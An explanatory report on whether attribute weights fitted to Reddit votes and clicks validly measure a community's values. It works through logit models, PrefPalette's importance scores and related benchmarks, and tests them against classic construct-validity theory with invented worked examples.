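# Measurement validity when inferring group values from behavioral traces

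## What does it mean to infer a group's values from its behavior?

Online platforms record which comments people vote up, which links they click, and how long they watch. Researchers and platform companies use these records to estimate what a community values. They describe each piece of content by a few properties, fit a statistical model that predicts the community's responses from those properties, and interpret the fitted numbers as a profile of its values. Psychologists more often measure values with questionnaires, and they have developed tests of whether a score measures what they think it does. Researchers who study measurement validity ask whether numbers fitted to votes and clicks could pass such tests.

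An invented example will help. A platform hosts two forums. In the advice community, people describe their problems and others reply. In the comedy community, people post jokes and others try to top them. Members of both can upvote any comment. An analyst rates every comment from 0 to 5 for how funny it is and for how supportive it is, fits the same model to the votes in each forum, and gets these numbers:

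| | Humor | Supportiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Comedy community | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Advice community | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Three natural conclusions go beyond what the votes record: that the advice community values support above humor, that the comedy community values humor above support, and that the comedy community values humor twice as much as the advice community does.

An upvote is a *behavioral trace*, a record that ordinary use of a platform leaves behind. Humor and supportiveness are *attributes*, or properties of content, and the *attribute scorer*, usually a language model, rates content on them. Each number in the table is an *attribute weight*, the influence of one attribute on the group's responses. A *value*, by contrast, is a lasting, general goal or standard by which people judge actions and things. Nobody can observe a value directly, which makes it a *construct*. In 1955, the psychologists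 Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as an attribute that researchers postulate in people and assume to show up in test performance. *Measuring Constructs* (Hoyle, Borsboom and Tay, 2025) widens the definition to cover groups, organizations and situations, and to admit measures other than tests. We need this wider definition to treat a forum's values as a construct.

A value inferred for a group may not describe any of its members. If half of an advice community loves jokes and the other half dislikes them just as strongly, the fitted humor weight is zero, even though no member is indifferent to jokes.

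### Liking, preferring and valuing

A member who upvotes a joke probably likes it, though she may also be thanking a friend or agreeing with the point. Liking is an attitude toward one item, while preferring compares two, so she can like both jokes, or neither, and still think one is better. Neither shows that she considers humor important in life. She might upvote jokes every lunch hour and still want her doctor, her children's teacher and her government to be entirely serious.

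The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of values many of these studies borrow, distinguishes values from attitudes and norms by their scope. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Attitudes and norms concern particular actions, objects or settings. Schwartz also holds that people rank their values and that trade-offs among competing values guide their actions. For example, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence while sacrificing some hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

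This last part of the theory explains much of the appeal of attribute weights, because a set of weights is also a list of trade-offs. In the advice community, one point of supportiveness is worth two points of humor. But these weights come only from upvotes on one forum, and a standard that holds across situations has to be observed in more than one. Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer basic value priorities even from survey answers about specific issues, since several values may lie behind any one answer. Someone who picks free speech as the country's most important goal may be a tolerant intellectual or a member of an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. An upvote is a more specific response than a survey answer and comes with less context.

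Schwartz's list has ten basic values: power (status and control over people and resources), achievement (success by social standards), hedonism (pleasure), stimulation (excitement and novelty), self-direction (independent thought and action), universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature), benevolence (the welfare of people one knows), tradition (respect for inherited customs and ideas), conformity (restraint of impulses that might upset others or break social norms) and security (safety and stability). The values form a circle. Schwartz (2022) explains in *Understanding values* that pursuing one value tends to conflict with some of the others and fit well with the rest, and that two broad oppositions organize the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence. A later version divides the same circle into 19 values.

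Supportiveness, in the example, is close to benevolence. Humor has no entry of its own, and a vote for a joke might serve hedonism, stimulation or neither. Many studies also score texts for the Schwartz values they express, so "tradition" becomes an attribute of a comment as well as a goal that a person may hold. A comedy community might reward earnest comments about family customs because they make good set-ups, even if its members don't value tradition. Researchers also look for values in traces other than votes. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes work by Borenstein and colleagues, who trained classifiers on what Reddit users write and found a strongly negative stance toward conformity in forums such as r/Vegan. That is evidence about what members express, which may not match what they upvote.

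The field uses "values" more loosely than Schwartz does. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, adopt a broad definition of values, "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, define social values as a community's fundamental principles and ideals. They then had a language model name the traits that might explain why 16,000 comments in 80 Reddit communities had drawn so many upvotes. Grouping these traits produced 64 "values" for 2016 and 72 for 2022. Humor and "relatable" were among the most widespread in both years, and so was "concise" in 2016. Concision is a property of comments that people reward, which this report calls an attribute, and it is hard to see it as a fundamental ideal of most of Reddit.

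### The model behind the weights

To see what a weight does say, it helps to have the formula. Take two comments under the same post, and write $x_{1k}$ and $x_{2k}$ for their levels of attribute $k$. If $w_k$ is the group's weight for that attribute, the probability that the group prefers comment 1 is

$$P(1 \text{ over } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \sum_k w_k\,(x_{1k} - x_{2k}).$$

The function on the left is the logistic function, and the model is a *logit* model. Suppose the two comments are equally supportive and comment 1 is one point funnier. In the comedy community, the weight on humor is 1, so $d = 1$ and the probability is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, or 0.73. In the advice community, where the weight is 0.5, the probability is 0.62. A weight of zero would give 0.5, the same as chance.

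Now suppose comment 2 is two points more supportive and comment 1 is still one point funnier. For the comedy community, $d = 1.0 - 0.4 = 0.6$, so comment 1 wins with probability 0.65. For the advice community, $d = 0.5 - 2.0 = -1.5$, so that probability drops to 0.18.

Without the attributes, this is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at $\pi_i/(\pi_i + \pi_j)$. Taking logarithms turns the ratio of strengths into a difference, and the version above follows if a comment's log-strength is the weighted sum of its attributes. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and it is now used in developing large language models. The paper also sets out assumptions from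 which the model can be derived. One derivation requires that odds multiply. For example, if comment A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1. Each comment therefore has the same strength in every comparison. Real audiences may violate this assumption, since a joke loses some of its force beside another joke of the same kind.

One more point of humor multiplies the odds of winning by $e^{w}$, which is about 2.7 in the comedy community and 1.6 in the advice community. The formula has no term for motive, so this holds whether members value humor, are bored, or are following the crowd.

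### Three claims about one number

Anyone who calls such a weight a group's value and compares it with another group's is claiming that the weight measures a value, that the value is stable, and that the number is comparable between groups. Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true, but writers often make all three in a single sentence. For instance, *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) fitted weights to votes in 45 Reddit communities and reported which communities most and least "value" an attribute, while cautioning against over-interpretation.

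If funny comments in both forums tend to be short, and members scrolling on their phones vote for whatever they manage to finish, then the humor weight reflects brevity. The weight may be the same every month, and may even be comparable between forums if short comments really do have twice the effect on the comedy members' votes, but it doesn't measure how much anyone cares for humor. Whether that matters depends partly on one's view of measurement. Hoyle and colleagues note that a pragmatist judges a measurement by the predictions and manipulations it allows, whereas a realist takes it to approximate a real psychological attribute. A pragmatist who only wants to forecast next week's votes can accept a weight that reflects brevity. But the word "value" leads people to expect that the community will act on it elsewhere, and the realist's standard seems right for that use.

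Stability can fail even when the measurement is sound. Suppose the January weights reflect exactly what members of each forum care about, on a common scale. In February a popular video sends thousands of new people to the advice community, and by June they outnumber the old members and care much less about being supportive. The January figure was correct and comparable when it was measured, but it is wrong by June. This is consistent with defining values as lasting, because that definition applies to a person's values, while a forum's values can change within months as its membership changes.

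A change in values is easy to confuse with a change in circumstances. Schwartz cites a study by Clarke and colleagues of a four-item questionnaire that sorts people into materialists and post-materialists. Replacing the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many people counted as materialist. The jobs item classified more people as materialist when unemployment was high, and the prices item did so when inflation was high, so the count could change even if nobody's deeper priorities did.

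A failure of comparability is harder to see. Suppose both sets of weights reflect real and lasting priorities, but advice members vote more haphazardly, perhaps because many of them upvote every reply out of courtesy. Random voting pulls all the fitted weights toward zero. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* shows that a logit model contains a scale parameter $\mu$, which shrinks as the random part of choice grows, and that the data identify only the products $\mu w_k$. If $\mu$ is 1 for the comedy community and 0.5 for the advice community, the advice community's fitted weights of 0.5 for humor and 1.0 for supportiveness correspond to underlying weights of 1.0 and 2.0. Its members then care about humor as much as the comedy members do. Comparing fitted weights between the forums gives the wrong answer, but the ranking within each forum is still correct because halving both weights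 leaves supportiveness at twice humor.

### Who relies on the inference

Different uses of inferred values depend on different claims about them. A platform that ranks one community's feed needs weights that measure the right thing and remain stable, but it doesn't need to compare them with another community's. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) describes a feed of this kind for individual users of Twitter/X. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on the 19 Schwartz values, and the system multiplies the scores by weights between −1 and 1 and ranks the posts by the sum. The weights can come from the user's past behavior or from the user directly, and in the experiments people supplied their own through a questionnaire or a set of sliders. The resulting order was almost unrelated to the platform's engagement-driven order,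 with an average rank correlation of 0.06 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation). Since reweighting can change the order this much, a wrong set of weights could change most of what a person sees. Jahanbakhsh and her coauthors add that what people want in a feed may differ from their personal values, so even weights that accurately reflect the content someone wants might be a poor guide to that person's values.

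Moderators would use inferred values to find good contributions and to explain to newcomers what a community wants. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *The Language of Approval*, analyzed 11 million posts from 100 Reddit communities and suggested that community guidelines should teach the attributes that win approval. Posts that opened a broad discussion had about 43 percent higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help, and posts full of questions had about 30 percent lower odds. If the moderators of an advice community took these results as a statement of its values, they would discourage people from asking for advice.

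Automated moderation can go wrong by mispredicting votes, whether or not those votes reflect the community's values. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to identify comments that scored in the top 5 percent of their community. With plain prompting, the models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, missed more than 80 percent of them. They tended to overlook inside references, casual humor and direct personal experience. A moderation tool built that way would miss most of the comments members scored highest.

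The third use is to tune language models to particular communities. Lin and Wei (2026) argue in *CommunityBench* that this is a middle level between using one set of values for everybody and building a separate model for each person. They favor it partly because pooling votes evens out the noise in individual behavior. They built a test from Reddit votes in 6,919 communities, and the models they tried did worse on communities with fewer subscribers.

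In *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, Gerard and Volkova (2026) train a model without preference labels, steering it toward the kinds of reply that a community already accepts. One of their settings is eating disorder support forums. They warn that acceptance is not the same as endorsement or consent, and that it reflects the members most able or willing to take part. If the replies that persist in such a forum include tips for eating less, a model trained to treat acceptance as a measure of the group's values will learn to give those tips to people they could seriously harm.

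## How are attribute weights computed from votes and clicks?

The logit model requires an attribute score for every comment and a record of which comments people preferred. Votes provide that record, and so can clicks if the analyst pairs an item people clicked with one they saw but didn't click. Labeling millions of comments by hand for attributes like humor or respect for tradition would cost too much, so Li and colleagues' system, PrefPalette, uses language models to score them. It also replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, whose outputs are a different kind of number from the attribute weights of the comedy and advice communities, although they look similar.

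### Scoring the comments

PrefPalette has 19 attributes. Nine concern style and manner (formality, verbosity, directness, assertiveness, supportiveness, politeness, sarcasm, humor and empathy), and the other ten are Schwartz's basic values. For each attribute, a large language model, Llama 3 405B, is instructed to rewrite Reddit comments at five levels of that attribute while keeping the rest of the content the same. Li and colleagues took 100 comments from each of 680 communities, which makes 340,000 rewrites per attribute. Because the researchers chose the levels, they know the correct order of any two rewrites of the same comment. Five levels give ten such pairs per comment, or 680,000 per attribute.

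Nineteen small models, one per attribute, then learn to put the pairs in order. If $r_a(y)$ is the score that the model for attribute $a$ gives to text $y$, training minimizes

$$L_{\text{attr}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_a(y_{\text{high}}) - r_a(y_{\text{low}})\big).$$

Here $\sigma$ is again the logistic function, so this is a Bradley-Terry model that compares rewrites. The loss is 0.05 when the higher-level rewrite scores 3 points above the other, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 3.05 when the higher-level rewrite scores 3 points below.

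On pairs kept out of training, the scorers chose the correct order at least 98.4 percent of the time for every attribute. This shows that they reproduce the large model's rankings for each attribute, at least on text the large model wrote. The rewrites tend to change more than one thing. In a published example for supportiveness, the neutral version of a comment is two flat sentences, while the most supportive version is much longer and effusive, with exclamation marks. A scorer could order that pair correctly by detecting enthusiasm rather than supportiveness.

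### Fitting the votes

In the second stage, another language model reads a post $x$ and a comment $y$ together. Call its internal state $h$, a long list of numbers that encodes what it has read, and call the internal state of the scorer for attribute $i$ $h_i$. An attention layer, the part of the network that sets how much each input contributes, computes a relevance $e_i$ for each attribute and turns the 19 results into proportions:

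$$e_i = w_3^\top \tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 h + b_1) + b_2, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{k=1}^{19}\exp(e_k)}.$$

Training sets the values of $W_1$, $W_2$, $w_3$, $b_1$ and $b_2$. The function on the right is the *softmax*. The network mixes the scorers' states in these proportions, adds the mixture to its own state, and reduces the total to one approval score:

$$S(x,y) = w_p^\top\Big(h + \gamma\sum_{i=1}^{19}\alpha_i h_i\Big) + b_p.$$

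The number $\gamma$ sets how much the attributes count beside the text itself. It starts at 0.5, and training adjusts it. For two comments, where $y^+$ has more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) than $y^-$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log\sigma\big(S(x,y^+) - S(x,y^-)\big).$$

This is the logit model with $S$ in place of the weighted sum of attributes.

PrefPalette also drops the attribute term at random during training, with a probability that rises to 0.8 by the time training is 60 percent complete and then stays there. The aim is a model that can predict votes without running 19 scorers, so much of the training is done without the attributes.

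The last step is an average. For each community $k$, with $D_k$ its set of comments, the "importance" of attribute $i$ is

$$I_i^k = \frac{1}{|D_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_k}\alpha_i(x,y).$$

Many of the profiles match what a visitor to the forum would guess. In r/AskHistorians, where members expect long answers, verbosity and stimulation have the highest importance, and security and power have the lowest. Sarcasm and directness are the most important in r/MaliciousCompliance, which collects stories about obeying an order to the letter out of spite. Of all 45 communities, supportiveness has the most influence in r/raisedbynarcissists. Other results are harder to explain. Tradition is one of the top two attributes in r/2meirl4meirl, a forum for bleak memes about depression, and achievement has its greatest influence in r/nottheonion, which shares real news that reads like satire.

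### What "importance" leaves out

The softmax makes every $\alpha_i$ positive and makes the 19 of them sum to one. The average importance is therefore 1/19, or about 0.053, in every community, whatever its members care about. Multiplying out the approval score shows what has gone missing:

$$S(x,y) = w_p^\top h + \gamma\sum_{i=1}^{19}\alpha_i\,(w_p^\top h_i) + b_p.$$

Attribute $i$ contributes $\gamma\,\alpha_i\,(w_p^\top h_i)$. Since $\alpha_i$ cannot be negative, the direction of the effect depends on the other factors, and the importance score includes neither of them. Members of r/2meirl4meirl may upvote comments that honor tradition or comments that mock it, and tradition could have a high importance either way. (In r/AskHistorians, a small check against human ratings suggests that the direction is positive for the top attributes.)

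The importance scores also don't measure how strongly the attributes affect the predictions in absolute terms. If $\gamma$ were close to zero, the attributes would hardly affect the predictions, but the scores would still sum to one. The constant $b_2$ cancels because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor.

A simpler calculation, which ignores the signs and divides each weight by the total, shows the same two losses. The comedy community has weights of 1.0 for humor and 0.2 for supportiveness, and we can compare it with two more invented forums. One is a bereavement forum whose members dislike jokes as much as the comedy community's members like them. The other is a forum whose members barely respond to either attribute.

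| | Humor weight | Supportiveness weight | Humor's share | Chance that a comment one point funnier wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy community | 1.0 | 0.2 | 83% | 0.73 |
| Bereavement forum | −1.0 | 0.2 | 83% | 0.27 |
| Indifferent forum | 0.1 | 0.02 | 83% | 0.52 |

PrefPalette's attention is more complicated than this division, but its output has the same gap. The output also depends on which attributes are listed. Adding a twentieth attribute would take weight from the other nineteen even if the community had not changed. So if humor scores 0.08 in one forum and 0.04 in another, members of the first don't necessarily care twice as much about humor, and they may not like it at all.

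An ordinary regression coefficient avoids these problems. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal and colleagues model the log-odds that a post lands in the top quarter of its community's scores for the month:

$$\text{logit}\,P = \beta^\top A + \theta^\top(A \times \text{new}) + \text{controls}.$$

$A$ holds the post's attributes, "new" marks authors whose accounts are less than 90 days old, and the controls cover the author's record, the community and the time of posting. A one-standard-deviation rise in attribute $k$ multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta_k}$ for established authors and by $e^{\beta_k + \theta_k}$ for new ones. Opening a broad discussion has a coefficient of about 0.36, and filling a post with questions has one of about −0.36, a difference in sign that a positive share could not show. The study pools 100 communities and estimates one $\beta$ for all of them, so it yields no profile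 of any single community. An analyst who wanted profiles could fit the model to each community separately.

### Where the accuracy comes from

PrefPalette picks the comment with more votes 84.9 percent of the time, averaged over 45 communities, and GPT-4o does so 57.9 percent of the time. Li and colleagues report this difference of 27 percentage points as a 46.6 percent gain, which is relative to GPT-4o's accuracy. Comparing the models they tested in between shows where the gain comes from.

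| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with no training on the votes | 57.9% |
| Small model trained on posts, comments and votes | 80.9% |
| The same, with time of posting | 83.7% |
| Attribute scores added as text | 84.0% |
| Scorers' internal states added (PrefPalette) | 84.9% |

Training on the votes accounts for 23 of the 27 points, the time of posting for 2.8, and the attributes for 1.2. The gain from the attributes is probably real, since training runs varied by only about 0.3 points. But the model's 85 percent accuracy is not a good reason to trust the community profiles, because it comes much more from the text and the time of posting than from the attributes. A model with quite different attention weights might predict the votes almost as well.

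It is hard to tell how much of even the 1.2-point gain comes from the attributes. Giving the model the plain scores raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, and the other 0.9 came with the scorers' internal states. Li and colleagues credit the flexible weighting of attributes, but each internal state comes from a whole language model that has processed the comment, and it can carry information about topic, length or vocabulary as well as the attribute it was trained to score. Adding 19 scorers trained on meaningless attributes would show how much of the gain comes from the extra networks alone.

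The two families of attributes also overlap. Average accuracy is 84.5 percent with only the nine style attributes and 84.4 percent with only the ten Schwartz values. Adding the Schwartz values to the style attributes raises accuracy by 0.4 points. In r/Conservative, accuracy is 75.4 percent with either family or with both. The votes there can't show whether members respond to traditional values or to the style in which people express them, yet the softmax divides the importance between the two.

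The 1.2-point gain is what the attributes add to a model that already reads the text. Such a model can pick up much of a joke's humor without a separate score, so the gain doesn't show that humor and the other attributes hardly matter to voters. They might contribute much more on their own. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that sees only a text's scores on criteria people can put into words with one that also sees the text. The comparison covers 42 prediction tasks, including votes for jokes and stories, and uses AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, where 0.5 is guessing.

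For upvotes on stories in r/WritingPrompts, the criteria scored 0.665 and the full model 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the criteria accounted for 0.165 of 0.292, or about 57 percent of what was predictable. More criteria would not have helped much, since going from 8 to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated ceiling was 0.668. Some of the full model's lead came from irrelevant cues, but correcting for them lowered its score only toward 0.73, still above the criteria. For r/Jokes, the criteria accounted for about 85 percent of what was predictable. This suggests that a list of attributes can describe most of what a joke forum rewards and still miss a large part of what a fiction forum rewards. Across all the tasks, Spangher and colleagues found that nameable criteria accounted for the smallest share of what was predictable in community votes and the largest in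 selections by editors and judges. PrefPalette's 19 attributes would probably do worse than these criteria, because they were a fixed list, whereas these criteria came from a search for whatever predicted the outcome.

### Curves, named values and classifiers

PrefPalette grew out of an earlier system by several of the same researchers, which did preserve direction and size. Park, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VALUESCOPE*, adapted a model from the 1960s in which the psychologist Jackson plotted a group's approval against how far a person takes some behavior. Their system has a language model rewrite a comment at five levels of, say, formality. It then predicts the net votes for the original $a$ and the rewrite $a'$, and compares the two changes:

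$$\Delta\phi = \Phi(a') - \Phi(a), \qquad \Delta\psi = \Psi(a') - \Psi(a).$$

$\Phi$ is a comment's formality score, and $\Psi$ is its predicted votes in one community. In the paper's illustration, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises formality from 0.2 to 0.4 and predicted votes from 2 to 5, so a 0.2 increase in formality adds 3 predicted votes. Averaging over many comments at each formality level gives a curve. Its peak, called the *point of maximum return*, is the formality level the community likes best.

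A curve can show patterns that a single weight would hide. In the politics communities, predicted approval was nearly flat from formal to neutral comments, then fell steeply as they became casual. A straight-line weight would suggest that members moderately prefer formality, when they seem content with anything short of casual. But nobody voted on the rewrites used to produce the curves. The vote predictor chose the better of two real comments 73.9 percent of the time on average across 13 communities, but the curves depend on its accuracy on artificial ones. Annotators who knew the communities judged 71 percent of the rewrites suitable to post, against 91 percent of the originals. Park and colleagues had a good reason to use rewrites anyway, because r/shittyaskscience is mostly sarcastic and r/askscience mostly serious, so real comments offer few examples of the opposite style in either.

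These designs all start from a list of attributes that the researchers chose, but in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate the attributes. The model was given each highly upvoted comment, the preceding comment and the community's description, and produced up to three keywords to explain the votes. The researchers then clustered the keywords (249 distinct ones for 2016 and 393 for 2022) into the final lists of values. In a check of 160 comments, two annotators found that 77 percent of the extracted values were present.

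A value can be present in a popular comment without having made it popular. GPT-4o labeled about half of the 2016 comments and a third of the 2022 comments as humorous, but if unpopular comments are funny just as often, humor doesn't raise the score. The extraction used no unpopular comments, so it can't rule this out. "Prosociality", which covers politeness, compassion and positivity, appeared as a value in 56 of the 80 communities in 2016. But when Goyal and colleagues compared high-scoring with low-scoring comments, using older automatic measures of supportiveness, agreement and politeness, more prosocial comments had lower odds of a high score in 76 percent of the communities with a statistically significant result. The two measures differ, and the older one caught fewer than half of the comments that GPT-4o had labeled prosocial. The results therefore don't flatly contradict each other,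 but they still make the list of extracted values a poor guide to what earns votes.

GPT-4o also gave no value for 135 upvoted comments that it classed as unworthy of an upvote, 58 of them because of offensive or derogatory language. A method that drops such comments will make communities look more respectable than they are.

*VASTU*, the benchmark by Goyal and colleagues, restores the comparison. It has 75,000 comments from 15 communities, with votes from 2016 and 2017. Half are "high", above the 95th percentile of their community's scores, and half are "low", below the 70th. The comments in between are left out, which makes the two classes easier to tell apart. Given only the comment, the models scored as follows:

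| | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT (text encoder), trained per community | 0.74 |
| Logistic regression on text features, trained per community | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression, one model for all communities | 0.65 |
| Gemma-3-4B (small language model), fine-tuned | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | 0.60 |
| GPT-5-mini, best prompt | 0.57 |
| Ranking by lack of toxicity | 0.45 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini are well behind today's best models, so their scores apply only to those two. The gain from fitting each community separately is more informative here, because it means the same features predict approval differently in different communities. Named attributes again helped little, adding at most 0.01 once the model had a numerical summary of the text.

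The cutoffs affect the scores too. When Goyal and colleagues moved the "high" threshold from the 90th percentile to the 99th, ModernBERT's AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.79. The models' ranking stayed the same, but accuracy figures can't be compared between studies that selected comments differently.

Goyal and colleagues used SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the model's inputs, to find out which attributes influenced the predictions. Prosocial language contributed +0.121 on average in the advice communities and −0.056 in the gaming communities. Talking about oneself contributed +0.098 in advice and −0.070 in science. They interpreted these signs as approval and disapproval, which is plausible, since personal experience is useful in advice and suspect in science. But the signs are weaker evidence of direction than regression coefficients would be, because a coefficient measures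 how the prediction changes as an attribute increases, while in a linear model an attribute's SHAP contributions average to zero over the reference data whether people like it or hate it.

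## What would show that an attribute weight measures a value?

A model can predict votes well and still be wrong about why people cast them, so evidence that a weight measures a value must come from something other than the votes that produced it. Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests. An air force can check a pilot selection test against who finishes training, but psychologists can't check an anxiety questionnaire this way because nobody has a correct record of how anxious people are.

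In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl proposed getting around this by testing the measure and the theory behind it together. The theory describes how the construct should relate to other constructs and to things people can observe, and the researcher checks whether the scores behave that way. Cronbach and Meehl called this web of expected relations a *nomological network*. Evidence can come from differences between groups, correlations with other tests, the internal structure of the test, changes over time, or the process by which people arrive at their answers.

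If a weight on tradition measures the value Schwartz's theory describes, we would expect it to be higher in a forum for observant Catholics than in a forum for people who rush to buy new phones. We would also expect a pattern within each community, because tradition and hedonism lie on nearly opposite sides of Schwartz's circle of values. A community that rewards comments honoring custom should be less favorable to comments celebrating pleasure. In PrefPalette, hedonism and tradition are the two most important attributes for r/femalefashionadvice. These importance scores can't test the theory because they have no sign. The forum may like one attribute and dislike the other, as the theory predicts, or like both, which would count against the theory.

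Even if an attribute weight clearly failed a validity test, researchers would still have to work out why. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that the fault might lie in the measure, the theory or the design of the study.

### Two values, two methods

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) observed that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. Two questionnaires can agree because some people tick "agree" to everything. They therefore asked researchers to measure at least two traits by at least two methods and to publish all the correlations. *Convergent* evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. *Discriminant* evidence is a lack of agreement between measures of different traits.

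Suppose an analyst studies 60 communities. For each one she fits a vote weight for tradition and another for benevolence, and she surveys the members about how important each value is in their lives. Every community then has four numbers, which give six correlations across communities. Here are two invented outcomes:

| Measures compared | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition by votes and tradition by survey | 0.60 | 0.30 |
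| Benevolence by votes and benevolence by survey | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Tradition by votes and benevolence by votes | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Tradition by survey and benevolence by survey | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Tradition by votes and benevolence by survey | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Benevolence by votes and tradition by survey | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Outcome A supports the weights. Votes and surveys agree about each value, and they agree much less when the values differ.

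In outcome B, the surveys do not confirm the analyst's weights, though she could claim they do if she reported only the top two rows, because a correlation of 0.30 across 60 communities is statistically significant. The tradition weight predicts surveyed benevolence almost as well as it predicts surveyed tradition, and the two vote weights correlate with each other far more strongly than either correlates with the survey. Most of what they measure must therefore be something that votes share. It might be haphazard voting, which shrinks every weight in a community at once, or an attribute scorer that rates any earnest comment high on both values. The survey has a similar problem if members of some communities call every value very important.

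PrefPalette's importance scores would need extra care in such a table. Because the 19 scores in a community sum to one, they can't all rise together. If each has the same variance $s^2$ across communities and the average correlation between two of them is $\bar r$, the variance of their sum is

$$19s^2 + 19\cdot 18\,\bar r s^2 = 0, \qquad \text{so}\quad \bar r = -\tfrac{1}{18} \approx -0.06.$$

Low correlations between the attributes would follow from the arithmetic, and would not show that the model can tell one value from another.

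### Does the value have to cause the weight?

Samuel Messick argued that the many kinds of validity psychologists had listed by the 1980s were all evidence for a single judgment. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) treats validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a score and the actions they take because of it. A score can fail by leaving out part of the construct or by varying for reasons unrelated to it. A tradition weight from one forum can fail in both ways, because it leaves out how members treat customs at home and may rise because comments about custom are long. Messick also counted the consequences of using a score as evidence about its validity. On his account, the same weight could be valid for ordering a feed but invalid for writing a community's guidelines.

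In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue that validity is a simple idea that has been made complicated. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations may help a researcher find out whether a test meets these conditions, but they don't make the test valid.

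The disagreement matters here because a set of weights could produce outcome A without measuring values. Suppose people everywhere vote for comments that are on topic. In a religious forum, on-topic comments mention customs, so the fitted weight on tradition is high. The members also rate tradition highly in the survey because they are religious. In a forum for hospice volunteers, the same thing happens with benevolence. The weights match the survey ratings in both forums, but the members were voting for relevance. If the religious members moved to a chess forum, the tradition weight would disappear even though they still valued tradition.

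Comparing members of one forum would help, since they all face the same topic. If members who rate tradition highly in the survey also vote more for comments that honor it, relevance is a much less likely explanation. Modeling the value as a hidden cause of people's responses, as Milli, Belli and Hardt did for Twitter in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021), assumes the causal link without testing it.

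The requirement that the attribute exist is harder to meet for a group than for a person. If half a forum loves jokes and half dislikes them, the group's weight on humor may be zero, but there is no indifference toward humor to cause it. The safest reading is that individual values cause individual votes and the group's weight summarizes the result. Borsboom and his coauthors seem to have the right condition for calling a weight a value. Campbell and Fiske's table can show with fairly little effort that this condition fails, but it is a poor way to prove that the condition holds.

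Jacobs and Wallach (2021) brought these ideas into computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. They point out that many algorithms measure constructs nobody can observe, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending, and that harm often comes from a mismatch between the construct and the data used to measure it. For example, one health-care algorithm used past costs to represent medical need, although hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Votes, like costs, are attractive partly because they are already on record. Jacobs and Wallach's checklist includes convergent, discriminant and predictive validity, as well as the consequences of use.

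*Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to generative AI and separates four levels: the broad concept, a precise definition of it, the instrument, and the resulting measurements. For PrefPalette, the broad concept is everything people mean by tradition, and the precise definition is Schwartz's, a goal that guides a person's life. The instrument is a chain of language models fitted to votes, and the measurement is one importance score per community. The step from definition to instrument most needs evidence, because the definition concerns people but the instrument rates comments.

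### PrefPalette's check against human ratings

Li and colleagues ran a check with human raters in r/AskHistorians. For each of three attributes (stimulation, security and power), four trained annotators compared the comments in 100 pairs on a five-point scale. The researchers correlated the majority rating with the community's votes. For verbosity, they counted characters. The intervals below come from the standard formula for a correlation $r$ in $n$ pairs, which converts the two ends of $\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm 1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$ back to correlations.

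| Attribute | PrefPalette's importance | Correlation with votes | 95% interval for 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | High | 0.12 | |
| Stimulation | High | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.29 |
| Security | Low | −0.04 | −0.23 to 0.16 |
| Power | Low | −0.06 | −0.25 to 0.14 |

The verbosity row has no interval because counting characters needs no raters, and the researchers could have used far more than 100 pairs. They also found a correlation of −0.06 between length and votes in r/HighQualityGifs, where PrefPalette gives verbosity low importance.

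The order matches Li and colleagues' prediction, and they conclude that the check validates the model's weights. The support is weak, because all three intervals for the human ratings include zero and chance could easily produce a gap as large as the one between stimulation and power. A study would need about 780 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.10. Even if the importance scores meant nothing, the two "high" attributes would outrank the two "low" ones one time in six.

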